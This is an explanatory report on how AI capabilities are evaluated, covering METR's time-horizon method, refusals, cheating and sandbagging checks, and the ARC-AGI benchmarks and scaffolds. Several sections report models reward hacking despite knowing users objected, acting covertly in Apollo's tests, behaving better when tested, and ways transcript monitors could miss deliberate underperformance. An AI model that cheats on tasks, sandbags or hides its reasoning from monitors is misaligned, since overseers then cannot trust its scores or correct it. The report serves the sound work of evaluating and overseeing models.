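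In its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR used a margin mainly to allow for OpenAI's next models. It projected the growth in the time horizons of OpenAI's models six months ahead, assumed that OpenAI might have had a similar model 60 days before release, and took a value near the top of the resulting range. This gave a time horizon of 13.4 hours by April 2026, about five times the measured one. METR then used a still more cautious limit of 20 hours and judged that even a model with that horizon would pose little risk of automated AI research or rogue replication.

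A fivefold margin is much larger than any gain METR found from changing scaffolds, but METR warned that it would not cover an exceptional algorithmic breakthrough or a particularly large increase in computing power. Large margins are also practical only while models are well below the level of concern, because close to that level a fivefold margin would put nearly every new model above it.

### Refusals and helpful-only models

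When GPT-4 refused in early tests, METR's staff overrode the refusals by hand so that they would not hide the model's ability. Developers now often supply evaluators with a version that has fewer restrictions. OpenAI gave METR both the final GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version (METR, 2026). AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results with the models' cyber safeguards disabled.

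*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) estimates how much dangerous capability a model's refusals mask. It multiplies the share of dangerous questions the model answers by a score for its ability on harmless ones. A model that scores 80% on the harmless questions has an effective dangerous capability of 4% if it answers 5% of the dangerous ones, and 76% if it answers 95% of them without safeguards. In the two model families tested, Llama-3.1 and Qwen-2.5, the gap between the safeguarded and unsafeguarded versions widened as the models got larger, so a test that leaves refusals in place could miss more in the more capable models. The researchers caution that two families are too few to establish a general pattern, and that their method overestimates the danger if models are worse at dangerous questions than at harmless ones.

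Helpful-only models are dangerous to handle, and they can differ from the released model in more than their refusals. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 acted covertly 2.46% of the time across 24 simulated environments, compared with 28.36% for its helpful-only version. A helpful-only model is therefore a poor guide to the released model's propensities, though it is still a reasonable choice for testing capability. Evaluators who want to measure both capability and propensities need both versions.

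### When a model cheats

Most of the problems described so far make scores too low, but reward hacking makes them too high. METR looked for it in the main tests of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max by having a monitor based on GPT-5 examine 385 runs. The monitor flagged 27, and human reviewers confirmed 14 as cheating. The same monitor had caught 95% of a set of known examples from other models. Marking the 14 runs as failures cut the time horizon from about 3.8 hours to 2.7, though they were only 4% of the runs examined.

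METR also read through failed runs and found seven tasks that were ambiguous or assumed tools the agent didn't have. Removing them raised the horizon from 2.7 hours to 3.5. This correction is biased upward, since METR looked for faults only where the model had failed. When METR both removed these tasks and counted the cheating as success, the horizon rose to about 5.3 hours. METR still considered that far from concerning, so its conclusion didn't depend on how it handled the faulty tasks or the cheating.

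By June 2026 that was no longer true of the time horizon, given the gap between METR's estimates of 11 and over 270 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol. Discarding the cheating runs gave an estimate of 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, but left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. METR instead relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores from OpenAI to judge that the model was not significantly ahead of its rivals.

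Cheating is also evidence about propensity. METR found in 2025 that models cheated even though they knew it went against what the user wanted. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat. Less cheating would make scores easier to interpret. But METR had warned in June that it might become more worried if visible misbehaviour fell sharply, because models might have learned to avoid detection. It thought ordinary pre-release testing couldn't settle whether they had, because evaluators don't get enough access to a company's internal systems.

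### Deliberate underperformance

A capable model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. METR reported in February 2026 that AI systems typically detect when they are being tested and behave better during tests. But detecting a test does not by itself mean that a model is sandbagging. Apollo Research found a correlation between GPT-5's awareness of being tested and its honesty, but later concluded that this was not clear evidence that the awareness caused the honesty.

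To check whether a model is deliberately underperforming, evaluators look for written reasoning about holding back and for scores that don't fit with other evidence. In its 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, METR used an AI reviewer to read the model's written reasoning. The review helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be strategically underperforming, and also caught many cases of cheating. Such a review works only if the written reasoning reflects what the model is doing. METR has some evidence for this from a separate study, in which models could use clues to answer questions they couldn't feasibly answer otherwise. When a model needed written reasoning to use a clue, that reasoning almost always contained enough for a monitor to notice that it had used the clue. However, a model might not need written reasoning to make a simple decision to do badly, so a review could miss it.

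METR also asked OpenAI to complete an "assurance checklist" about matters that outsiders could not see for themselves. METR said the answers increased its confidence that its measurements and monitoring were not misleading. It left the specific wording out of the public report, as Sato, a member of its staff, explained in a forum comment. But METR published a summary of OpenAI's assurances on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a few months later. According to OpenAI:

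- it had not artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities;
- it had not directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning;
- the measured capabilities fitted the trend it expected from the computing power used in training;
- it knew of no evidence that directly contradicted METR's main results, and had shared any technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically;
- it did not rely on the model for critical safety or evaluation work, and required some human oversight of any security-critical work.

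The assurance about training is especially important for transcript review. If OpenAI had penalised the model for suspicious reasoning, the model might have learned to hide it, and clean transcripts would be much weaker evidence. The assurance about techniques and tools matters for ordinary elicitation because a developer usually knows its model far better than an outsider with two weeks' access. METR did not verify any of these statements, so their reliability depends on OpenAI being honest and knowing its model well enough to answer correctly.

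METR examined 81 transcripts of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's reasoning and found no sign that the model had considered deliberately underperforming, or sandbagging. Its monitor flagged seven, all false alarms. The monitor had previously caught 79% of artificial examples of sandbagging, so it could have missed some real ones, and the sample was small. METR put more weight on the model's scores agreeing with other benchmarks and with OpenAI's expectations. To hide a large jump in ability, the model would have had to hold back consistently across METR's tests and the other benchmarks. METR also thought the model was too unreliable on long tasks to carry out sophisticated sabotage, though this argument weakens as models improve.

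## How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's chart of models' time horizons against their release dates has greatly influenced how people think about AI progress. Transformer's essay *Against the METR graph* notes that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called the measurement behind the chart "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which announced the measure, explains the choice of task length. Agents often had the skill for each step of a task but struggled to complete many steps in sequence. Measuring tasks by how long they take humans also puts very different models on one scale. Most benchmarks are too hard for early models or too easy for later ones, but this scale can cover both a three-second question and a thirty-hour project.

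### From runs to a curve

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, describe the calculation. They first mark every run as a success or a failure. Some tasks produce a score instead, so these need a pass mark at about the level of a skilled person. All the RE-Bench problems, for example, count as eight-hour tasks, and an agent passes if it matches the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. METR then fits an S-shaped curve, the logistic function, to each model's results:

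p = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), where x = b × (log₂ h − log₂ t)

Here p is the probability that the model succeeds, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the model's 50% time horizon and b is the slope. If the task is as long as the horizon, x is zero and p is one half. Each doubling of the task's length lowers x by b, so p falls sharply with task length when b is large.

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 120 minutes and a slope of 0.6. Its 80% horizon is the task length at which p is 0.8, where x is the natural logarithm of 0.8/0.2, or about 1.39. Dividing by the slope gives 2.31, so the task must be 2.31 doublings shorter than 120 minutes, which is about 24 minutes. The ratio between the two horizons depends only on the slope. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to slopes between about 0.54 and 0.69.

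The value of t is usually the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded. If three people take 30, 60 and 240 minutes, the geometric mean is the cube root of the three times multiplied together, or about 76 minutes, compared with an ordinary average of 110. The logarithm of the geometric mean is the average of the logarithms of the times, so it suits a formula that uses only the logarithm of t.

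METR finds h and b by logistic regression, which picks the values that make the observed successes and failures most likely. METR gives less weight to tasks from large families, because similar tasks add less information. A task's weight is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so nine variants of one problem together count as much as three problems that have no variants.

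No theory of AI requires the logistic curve. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applies METR's method to mathematical programming puzzles, treats it as a convenient summary and compares it with a curve in which a model's chance of success decays exponentially with the time a human needs for the task. Success would follow the exponential curve if the model had the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute's worth of human work. The two curves ranked the models in much the same order, but they can differ greatly for tasks much longer or shorter than the horizon, as the predictions for a model with a two-hour horizon show.

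| Human time for the task | Logistic curve, slope 0.6 | Exponential decay |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 86% | 92% |
| 1 hour | 65% | 71% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 35% | 25% |
| 8 hours | 23% | 6% |
| 16 hours | 14% | 0.4% |

The choice of curve affects estimates of how often a model might complete a dangerous project several times longer than its horizon. It also affects horizons at high reliability. The same model's 99% horizon would be about 36 seconds on the logistic curve and 1.7 minutes on the other. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because doing so would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. METR expects the growth trend at high reliability to resemble the trends at 50% and 80%, which are very similar to each other.

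### Intervals and doubling times

METR calculates its intervals with a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly redrawing the data. METR picks task families at random, allowing repeats, until it has as many as the original suite. It does the same with the tasks in each family and the runs of each task, then fits the curve again. Kwa and colleagues did this 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the resulting time horizons form the interval.

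The interval therefore accounts for chance variation in the choice of tasks and in individual runs, but not for errors in the human times, mistakes in elicitation or undetected cheating. When ErnestScribbler added the uncertainty in the human times, the intervals widened by 14%.

The intervals for individual models can make the overall trend look less certain than it is. Two tasks that take people equally long may differ greatly in difficulty for AI. If a suite contains many tasks that are easy for AI, every model's horizon will be too high, but the growth from one model to the next may be about right. Kwa and colleagues were therefore more confident in the slope of the trend than in any one horizon. They fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons and found a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months, with an interval of 166 to 240 days.

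The yearly growth factor is 2 raised to the power of 12 divided by the doubling time in months. A seven-month doubling time means about 3.3-fold growth a year, or roughly 11-fold over two years. A doubling time of 3.6 months means about 10-fold growth a year, or roughly 100-fold over two years, so modest differences in doubling time greatly change forecasts.

### How the measurements changed

The first version, from March 2025, used 170 tasks and produced the seven-month doubling time. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. OpenAI's o3, which METR added in April 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes. This was above the long-run trend, an early hint that growth had sped up. Kwa and colleagues extended the trend and estimated that AI would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

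In January 2026 METR moved to a suite of 228 tasks. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of the 31, compared with six in the old suite, and used estimates for the rest. Task lengths are therefore least certain for the tasks that matter most for the newest models. METR published these 50% horizons, in minutes, with 95% intervals in brackets.

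| Model | 170 tasks | 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

On the new task suite, older models' horizons fell and newer models' rose, so growth looked faster. The doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131, which raises yearly growth from about 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold. Counting only from 2024, the doubling time dropped from 109 days to 89. METR considers the new suite better overall, but thinks its tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. If so, part of the apparent speed-up comes from changing the tasks.

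METR soon ran short of tasks that models failed. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and estimating it requires many successes and failures at nearby lengths. If a model passes most of the longest tasks, the crossing point depends on a handful of failures or is longer than any task in the suite.

Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, wrote that she did not take the 12 hours literally, partly because METR had so few very long tasks and had guessed many of their lengths. She still concluded that she had been too conservative. In January she had expected the best horizon at the end of the year to be about 24 hours, and within weeks a model had reached about half that.

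On 3 March METR also corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure that had affected its measurements. It issued its warning about measurements above 16 hours in May, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart. A measurement of either 20 or 60 hours would have shown little more than that the model's time horizon was long. In June, METR could not get a robust measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol because of cheating.

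Kinniment and colleagues published the next major version, with longer and more open-ended tasks, on 20 November 2026. Citing the news site The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If that pace held, horizons would grow from 40 hours to 167 hours, or one month of work, in a little over seven months. AI would reach that point around mid-2027, a year before the earliest date in the original projection.

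The rate may change. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a forum post about the January version, predicted that growth would return to a slower rate in 2026 or 2027, once companies were spending a sizeable share of their computing power on reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts. The November figure shows no slowdown yet. But Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check answers. The tasks behind METR's chart are largely of the same kind, so its growth rate may be a poor guide to other abilities.

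### Does human time measure difficulty for AI?

Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026) that no existing measure of AI capability has equal steps, as the Celsius scale does. A straight line on METR's chart means that horizons are doubling at a steady rate, but AI is not necessarily improving steadily, because one doubling may require much more new ability than another.

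The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found a stretch of METR's scale where this happens. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* reanalyses METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks. METR's formula assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption and fitted a flexible curve to the data, shared by all the models, that converts human time into difficulty for AI.

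The curve is close to a straight line over most of the range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. On average, a task that takes a person 20 minutes is hardly more difficult for AI than one that takes five. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on the chart. Nguyen and Fithian tested their method by holding back some task families and predicting the results on them from the rest. Their predictions beat those of a strong version of METR's method on all 12 measures, although for most individual models the difference could have been due to chance.

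The correction mainly affects models from around GPT-4's time. Estimates for six models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes changed substantially, and some moved outside METR's 95% intervals. The methods nearly agree on the strongest models. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. They also estimated each model's general ability on the suite without expressing it in minutes. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's chart almost perfectly. The chart is good evidence of rapid progress on these tasks, even where its figures in minutes are misleading.

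METR's researchers had already looked for problems with the curve. Kwa and colleagues described the fit as fairly good but noted a jump in success between tasks shorter than a minute and longer ones. METR later tried flexible curves too, fitting a separate one to each model, but they predicted no better than the simple formula. Nguyen and Fithian think their flexible curve predicted better because all the models shared it. METR also never presented the horizon as a measure of AI's real-world effect. Its 2025 announcement said that capabilities were clearly rising very fast in some sense, but that the practical effect was unclear.

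A similar flat or steep stretch could exist among very long tasks. The longest tasks in METR's suite at the time of the reanalysis took about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect the straight line to continue beyond that. If week-long tasks turned out to be hardly more difficult for AI than two-day ones, horizons could rise sharply after a small improvement in AI. This is a good reason to publish the relation between human time and difficulty alongside any horizon calculated from the longer tasks.

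### Errors in the human times

METR's estimates of human task times are uncertain, but much of the error cancels out of the horizons' growth rate. If every task takes people twice as long as METR estimates, every model's horizon doubles and the doubling time stays the same. In ErnestScribbler's analysis, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3.

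A factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings, so at the latest pace it would shift the date when models reach a given horizon by only about four months. But whether a particular model's horizon is 10 hours or 23 matters a great deal to someone deciding if it can be left alone with a 15-hour task. METR likewise trusts the trend more than the individual values.

An error that grows with the length of the task would not cancel out. ErnestScribbler worries that METR may have assigned stronger people to harder tasks, and has asked METR for the data to check. If it did, METR would have underestimated the length of the harder tasks relative to the easier ones. The horizons of recent models would then be too low, and true growth would be faster than the chart shows.

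ErnestScribbler's result also holds only for a fixed set of tasks. Switching to the January 2026 suite changed the doubling time since 2023 by about a fifth. Kwa and colleagues found a larger difference when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a standard collection of coding problems from open-source projects. The doubling time was around 70 days on that collection, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. They suspected that the collection's time estimates, which assume a programmer who knows the project well, were too low for the easier problems. The doubling time is therefore much less sensitive to errors in timing people on METR's tasks than to the choice of tasks and people.

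### Tidy tasks and real work

The most damaging criticism is that METR's tasks are much cleaner than real work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six leading models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research organisation. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, though two top its index of AI capabilities.

Naam also found a widening gap when he compared extrapolated METR horizons with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. He estimated that the best models in September 2026 had a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% reliability. That was 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which puts the internal horizons at roughly 12 and 9 minutes. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolated one.

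Part of this gap may arise because the measurements time different people. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors a small set of coding jobs from METR's own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The AI agents' results matched what the contractors' times predicted and were worse than the maintainers' times predicted. If the companies' figures are based on the time of employees who know the code, an AI with a horizon of several hours on METR's scale could easily have one of under an hour on the companies' scale. A factor of 18 is still far less than 133, so messier work and the uncertainty of Naam's extrapolation probably explain some of the rest.

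METR largely accepts the criticism and says that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate all jobs. But it also has evidence that messiness affects how well models perform more than how quickly they improve. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as limited resources or surroundings that change during the task. For a given task length, models did worse on messier tasks, but they improved at a similar rate on the messier and tidier halves.

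That gives METR's method some limited support. Even the messier tasks had automatic scoring, and the paper says its checks do not rule out much slower progress on the work needed to automate software engineers' jobs. METR's follow-up work found similar exponential trends in several other fields, though the time horizons differed greatly. The method does not suit some fields. Nguyen and Fithian recall that METR found little connection between human time and AI success on tasks that involve understanding video, so a horizon there would mean very little. METR has started to address the criticism where it matters most for AI research by adding long tasks that need judgement.

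### What a horizon says about danger

Several feared harms, such as rogue replication, require a long stretch of technical work without human help, so short horizons were good evidence that models could not cause them. The reported horizon for GPT-6 Astra is about twice the 20 hours that METR used as a cautious limit in November 2025, so a horizon alone is no longer enough to rule these harms out. The new figure does not prove that the model is dangerous, because METR never treated 20 hours as the point at which danger begins.

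A 50% success rate may be enough for a criminal who can easily retry, but it is much less useful when every step has to work. A rogue AI that had to complete ten tasks in a row, with an independent 50% chance of success at each, would complete all ten about once in a thousand attempts. At 80% each, it would do so about one time in nine. The 80% horizon is therefore often more relevant for plans that a single mistake would ruin.

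The average also does not show which tasks a model can do, because outcomes tend to repeat when a model retries the same task, as GPT-5's often did on tasks near its horizon. Nguyen and Fithian looked at sets of repeated runs of the same model on the same task. If the fitted curves were right and the runs independent, about 60% of these sets would have had the same outcome every time, but 83% did. A model might therefore complete a particular dangerous task almost always or almost never, and only a test of that task or a close proxy can settle which.

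The horizon measures how difficult a task is, though people also often mistake it for how long an AI can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model with a 16-hour horizon might finish a job that takes a person two working days in an afternoon, which leaves anyone watching it less time to notice a problem.

A time horizon does not measure a model's willingness to do harm or the strength of its safeguards. A model that cannot finish a project alone may still greatly help a person who can do the missing steps. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude, so a long horizon in software is weak evidence about a model's skill in a biology laboratory or its ability to solve an unfamiliar kind of problem.

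## ARC-AGI as a test of general reasoning

ARC-AGI is a series of tests that measure how well people and AI systems solve unfamiliar puzzles, where broad knowledge is little help. The AI researcher François Chollet introduced the first version in 2019. In 2024 he and Mike Knoop founded the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that maintains the tests, runs AI models on them and holds a yearly competition. ARC-AGI is not a dangerous-capability evaluation, because its puzzles don't involve weapons, hacking or any other harm. But many people treat its scores as a sign of how close AI is to human-level intelligence, and a sudden rise may also interest people who worry about AI's dangers.

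### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet's 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* proposed judging a system by how efficiently it acquires new skills. Existing skill is a poor guide because a developer can build a system that excels at one task, such as the board game Go, but cannot learn another. On this view, a person who works out an unfamiliar game in five minutes shows more intelligence than a program that needed millions of practice rounds to play it equally well. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's technical report on the newest version of the ARC-AGI benchmark, similarly defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

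A test of learning is unfair if some test-takers already know the material. ARC-AGI therefore assumes only what psychologists call core knowledge, the basic understanding that people share regardless of education. This includes knowing that objects persist and collide, that shapes can be symmetrical or have holes, that things fall and bounce, and that some things pursue goals. The designers leave out letters, numbers, pictures of real objects and conventions such as green for "go". This removes much of the advantage that language models usually get from having read so much.

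### A grid puzzle

ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 consist of puzzles made of coloured grids. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid.

Suppose each starting grid has three shapes on a black background. In one example, the large shape is blue, the medium one red and the small one green, and the finished grid contains only the large shape, now green. The solver might guess that the largest shape always turns green. A second example rules this out: the large shape is yellow, the medium one green and the small one red, and the large shape turns red. But if the small shape was at the bottom both times, the colour might come from the lowest shape. A third example, with the small shape at the top, shows that the largest shape takes the colour of the smallest and the others disappear.

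Memorising past ARC-AGI puzzles doesn't help, because each puzzle has its own rule and gives too few examples to learn that rule statistically. ARC-AGI-2 keeps the format but combines rules, so a puzzle might also require the solver to flip a shape if it has a hole, or to look up its new colour in a key in the corner. People take about 30 seconds on average to solve a version 1 puzzle and about 300 seconds to solve a version 2 puzzle.

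### A game without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and has at most five keys, an undo button and the ability to click on a cell. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't matter. ARC Prize doesn't tell the player the rules or the goal.

In this invented example, the player must work out a game's rules and goal by playing it. The screen contains a blue square, some grey lines, an orange ring, an orange outline in the far corner and a row of white cells along the bottom. The player presses a key, the square moves left and a white cell disappears, so moves may be limited. The grey lines turn out to be walls. The outline looks like a target, but when the player steers the square into it, nothing happens. On the way back, the square touches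 the ring and turns orange. The player returns to the outline, and the level ends. The goal was to match the outline's colour and then reach it. Later levels might add a second ring, or one that moves.

A player has to explore, work out how the game works, infer the goal and plan how to reach it. Grid puzzles mainly test the ability to work out rules, since the solver gets all the evidence at the start.

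ARC Prize had ten members of the public try each game and considered it for inclusion only if at least two of them completed every level. It also ran programs that pressed keys at random, to check that random play would rarely succeed.

### Scoring by actions

ARC-AGI-3 measures efficiency by counting actions. A model's score for a level is the number of actions people need divided by the number the model needs, squared. If people need 20 actions and a model needs 40, it scores (20/40)², or 25%. At 100 actions it would score 4%, and ARC Prize stops the attempt at that point to save money. A cap on each level's score, slightly above the human level, prevents one clever shortcut from distorting the result.

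Later levels count more toward the score. In a five-level game, the first level has one fifteenth of the weight and the last has five fifteenths. A model that completes the first three levels in as many actions as people take, then gets stuck, scores 40%. If it completes the same levels in twice as many actions as people, it scores only 10%.

The human baseline is roughly the median among testers who completed the level, excluding those who gave up, so 100% is a demanding standard. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the testers' game logs that the average person scored 48% on the public games. ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve every game means that some people completed each one, but a typical person would score far below 100%.

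Counting actions also leaves out most of the resources an AI system uses. A model can reason for any length of time between moves without losing points. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got a near-perfect score at a cost of $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, human testers cost about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. Astra therefore used experience, the resource that matters most in Chollet's definition, very efficiently, but it cost far more per game than the human testers.

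### Public, semi-private and private games

ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games, which anyone can play, and 110 hidden ones. ARC Prize uses 55 of the hidden games, the semi-private set, to test commercial models. These tests send the games through the companies' computers, so ARC Prize requires the companies to retain no data and accepts that some material may leak anyway. It keeps the other 55, the private set, for its competition, in which entries run offline.

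Scores on the public games are weak evidence of general ability, because ARC Prize has released a program that scores 100% on them all by replaying human moves. The hidden games are a better test, but it is unclear whether they are harder. The technical report describes the public games as deliberately easier, while ARC Prize's testing policy says they are harder than the semi-private ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public set and 7.8% on the semi-private set, which fits the technical report better. ARC Prize watches the gap between scores on the two sets for signs of leaked or memorised games, but that gap is hard to interpret without knowing which set is harder.

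Keeping the test puzzles secret also doesn't stop a company from training on similar ones. A model can invent puzzles, solve them, check its answers automatically and train on the reasoning that worked, millions of times over. ARC Prize believes that frontier models have absorbed ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 through some training like this, whether or not the companies intended it. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt contained only numbers and didn't mention ARC-AGI, but the model's reasoning referred to green and magenta, the colours ARC-AGI uses for those numbers. For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize deliberately made the hidden games unlike the public ones.

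### How quickly the scores rose

ARC-AGI-1 remained difficult for AI systems for about five years. In 2020, the winner of the first competition solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles with a brute-force search through combinations of hand-written rules. Language models did worse, with GPT-4o reaching only 5% in 2024. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* then reported that OpenAI's o3, an early model that reasons at length before answering, scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on the public puzzles, and it later released a different version. Even so, the jump was good evidence that reasoning models could do something new, because making earlier models larger had barely improved their scores.

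ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. That year's competition drew 1,455 teams, and two NVIDIA researchers won with a score of 24.03%, using a small model that cost $0.20 per puzzle to run, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that Yi-Chia Chen won a year later with 91.25% and that four teams passed 85%, the threshold for the previously unclaimed Grand Prize. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) confirms that Chen's score came from the hidden part of the test.

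Competition entries are built for this one test, so the rise in scores only partly reflects a rise in general ability. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard using a compressed open-source language model on four modest chips. Several agents wrote and tested programs that might reproduce the examples, and another step inspected and revised their answers. Frieder attributes the result to many small choices in design and training. But an entry also depends heavily on its underlying model, and open models improved greatly in the same year.

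Scores rose much faster on ARC-AGI-3 than on its predecessors. At launch, the best frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5% on the semi-private games. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% soon afterwards. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the scaffold.

### Two settings that tripled a score

GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 puzzled OpenAI, because the same model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics, and had finished the video game *Pokémon FireRed*. OpenAI's staff examined the model's attempts and found that ARC Prize's scaffold caused much of the trouble.

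GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned privately before each move, and the scaffold discarded that reasoning once the model had moved. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again every turn. The scaffold also deleted the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, so in a long game the model lost its early discoveries as well.

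OpenAI turned on two settings it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning between moves. The other, compaction, summarises a long conversation instead of cutting off its beginning. With both on, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%. The comparison is doubtful. Opus 5's score nearly quadrupled the official record of 7.8%, so it almost certainly came from the semi-private games, whereas OpenAI used the public ones. GPT-5.6 Sol's improvement from 13.3% to 38.3% is more reliable because OpenAI kept the model and the games the same.

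Chollet largely accepted the criticism. He would still exclude scaffolds that were built for ARC-AGI or contained knowledge of its format, but he did not object to general settings that every customer can use. He acknowledged that differences between companies' settings might make comparisons less equal, but thought this acceptable if testers reported the settings and the cost.

ARC Prize now reports two scores. Its standard scaffold gives every model the same minimal interface, and the model must write down anything it will need later. The Provider Adapter uses the model developer's own memory features, which for OpenAI are the two settings above. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games with both the scaffold and the adapter, at six levels of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

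| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost (rounded) | Adapter cost (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

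Reasoning effort hardly mattered with the adapter. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that Astra did better with the adapter and no reasoning than with the standard scaffold and maximum reasoning. Oddly, a little reasoning produced a lower score than none with the standard scaffold, possibly because a model with its private reasoning switched off thinks in its visible reply, which that scaffold keeps.

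Scores on the standard scaffold rose eightfold in about two months, from GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% to Astra's 62.7%. Many news outlets, including Constantin's own, instead compared the 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, which is not a fair comparison because Astra did not use the standard scaffold for that score.

### The case for each scaffold

ARC Prize uses a standard scaffold to treat companies alike and to limit how much human ingenuity affects the score. A score obtained with a custom scaffold partly measures how well the scaffold's designers understood the games. In one public game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% by itself and 97.1% with a scaffold from researchers at Duke University. In another, it scored 0% both ways. The Duke team had developed its scaffold on three public games, and its strategy worked on some other games but failed completely on the rest.

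Specialised scaffolds can be very effective on games their designers can see. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened and use it to plan. They reported 99% with two Claude models. They also used a stronger model to rerun the games that scored below 80 and kept the better result, which raises the average. But they did not retrain the models, so models that scored very low on the official test could play these games well with the right scaffold.

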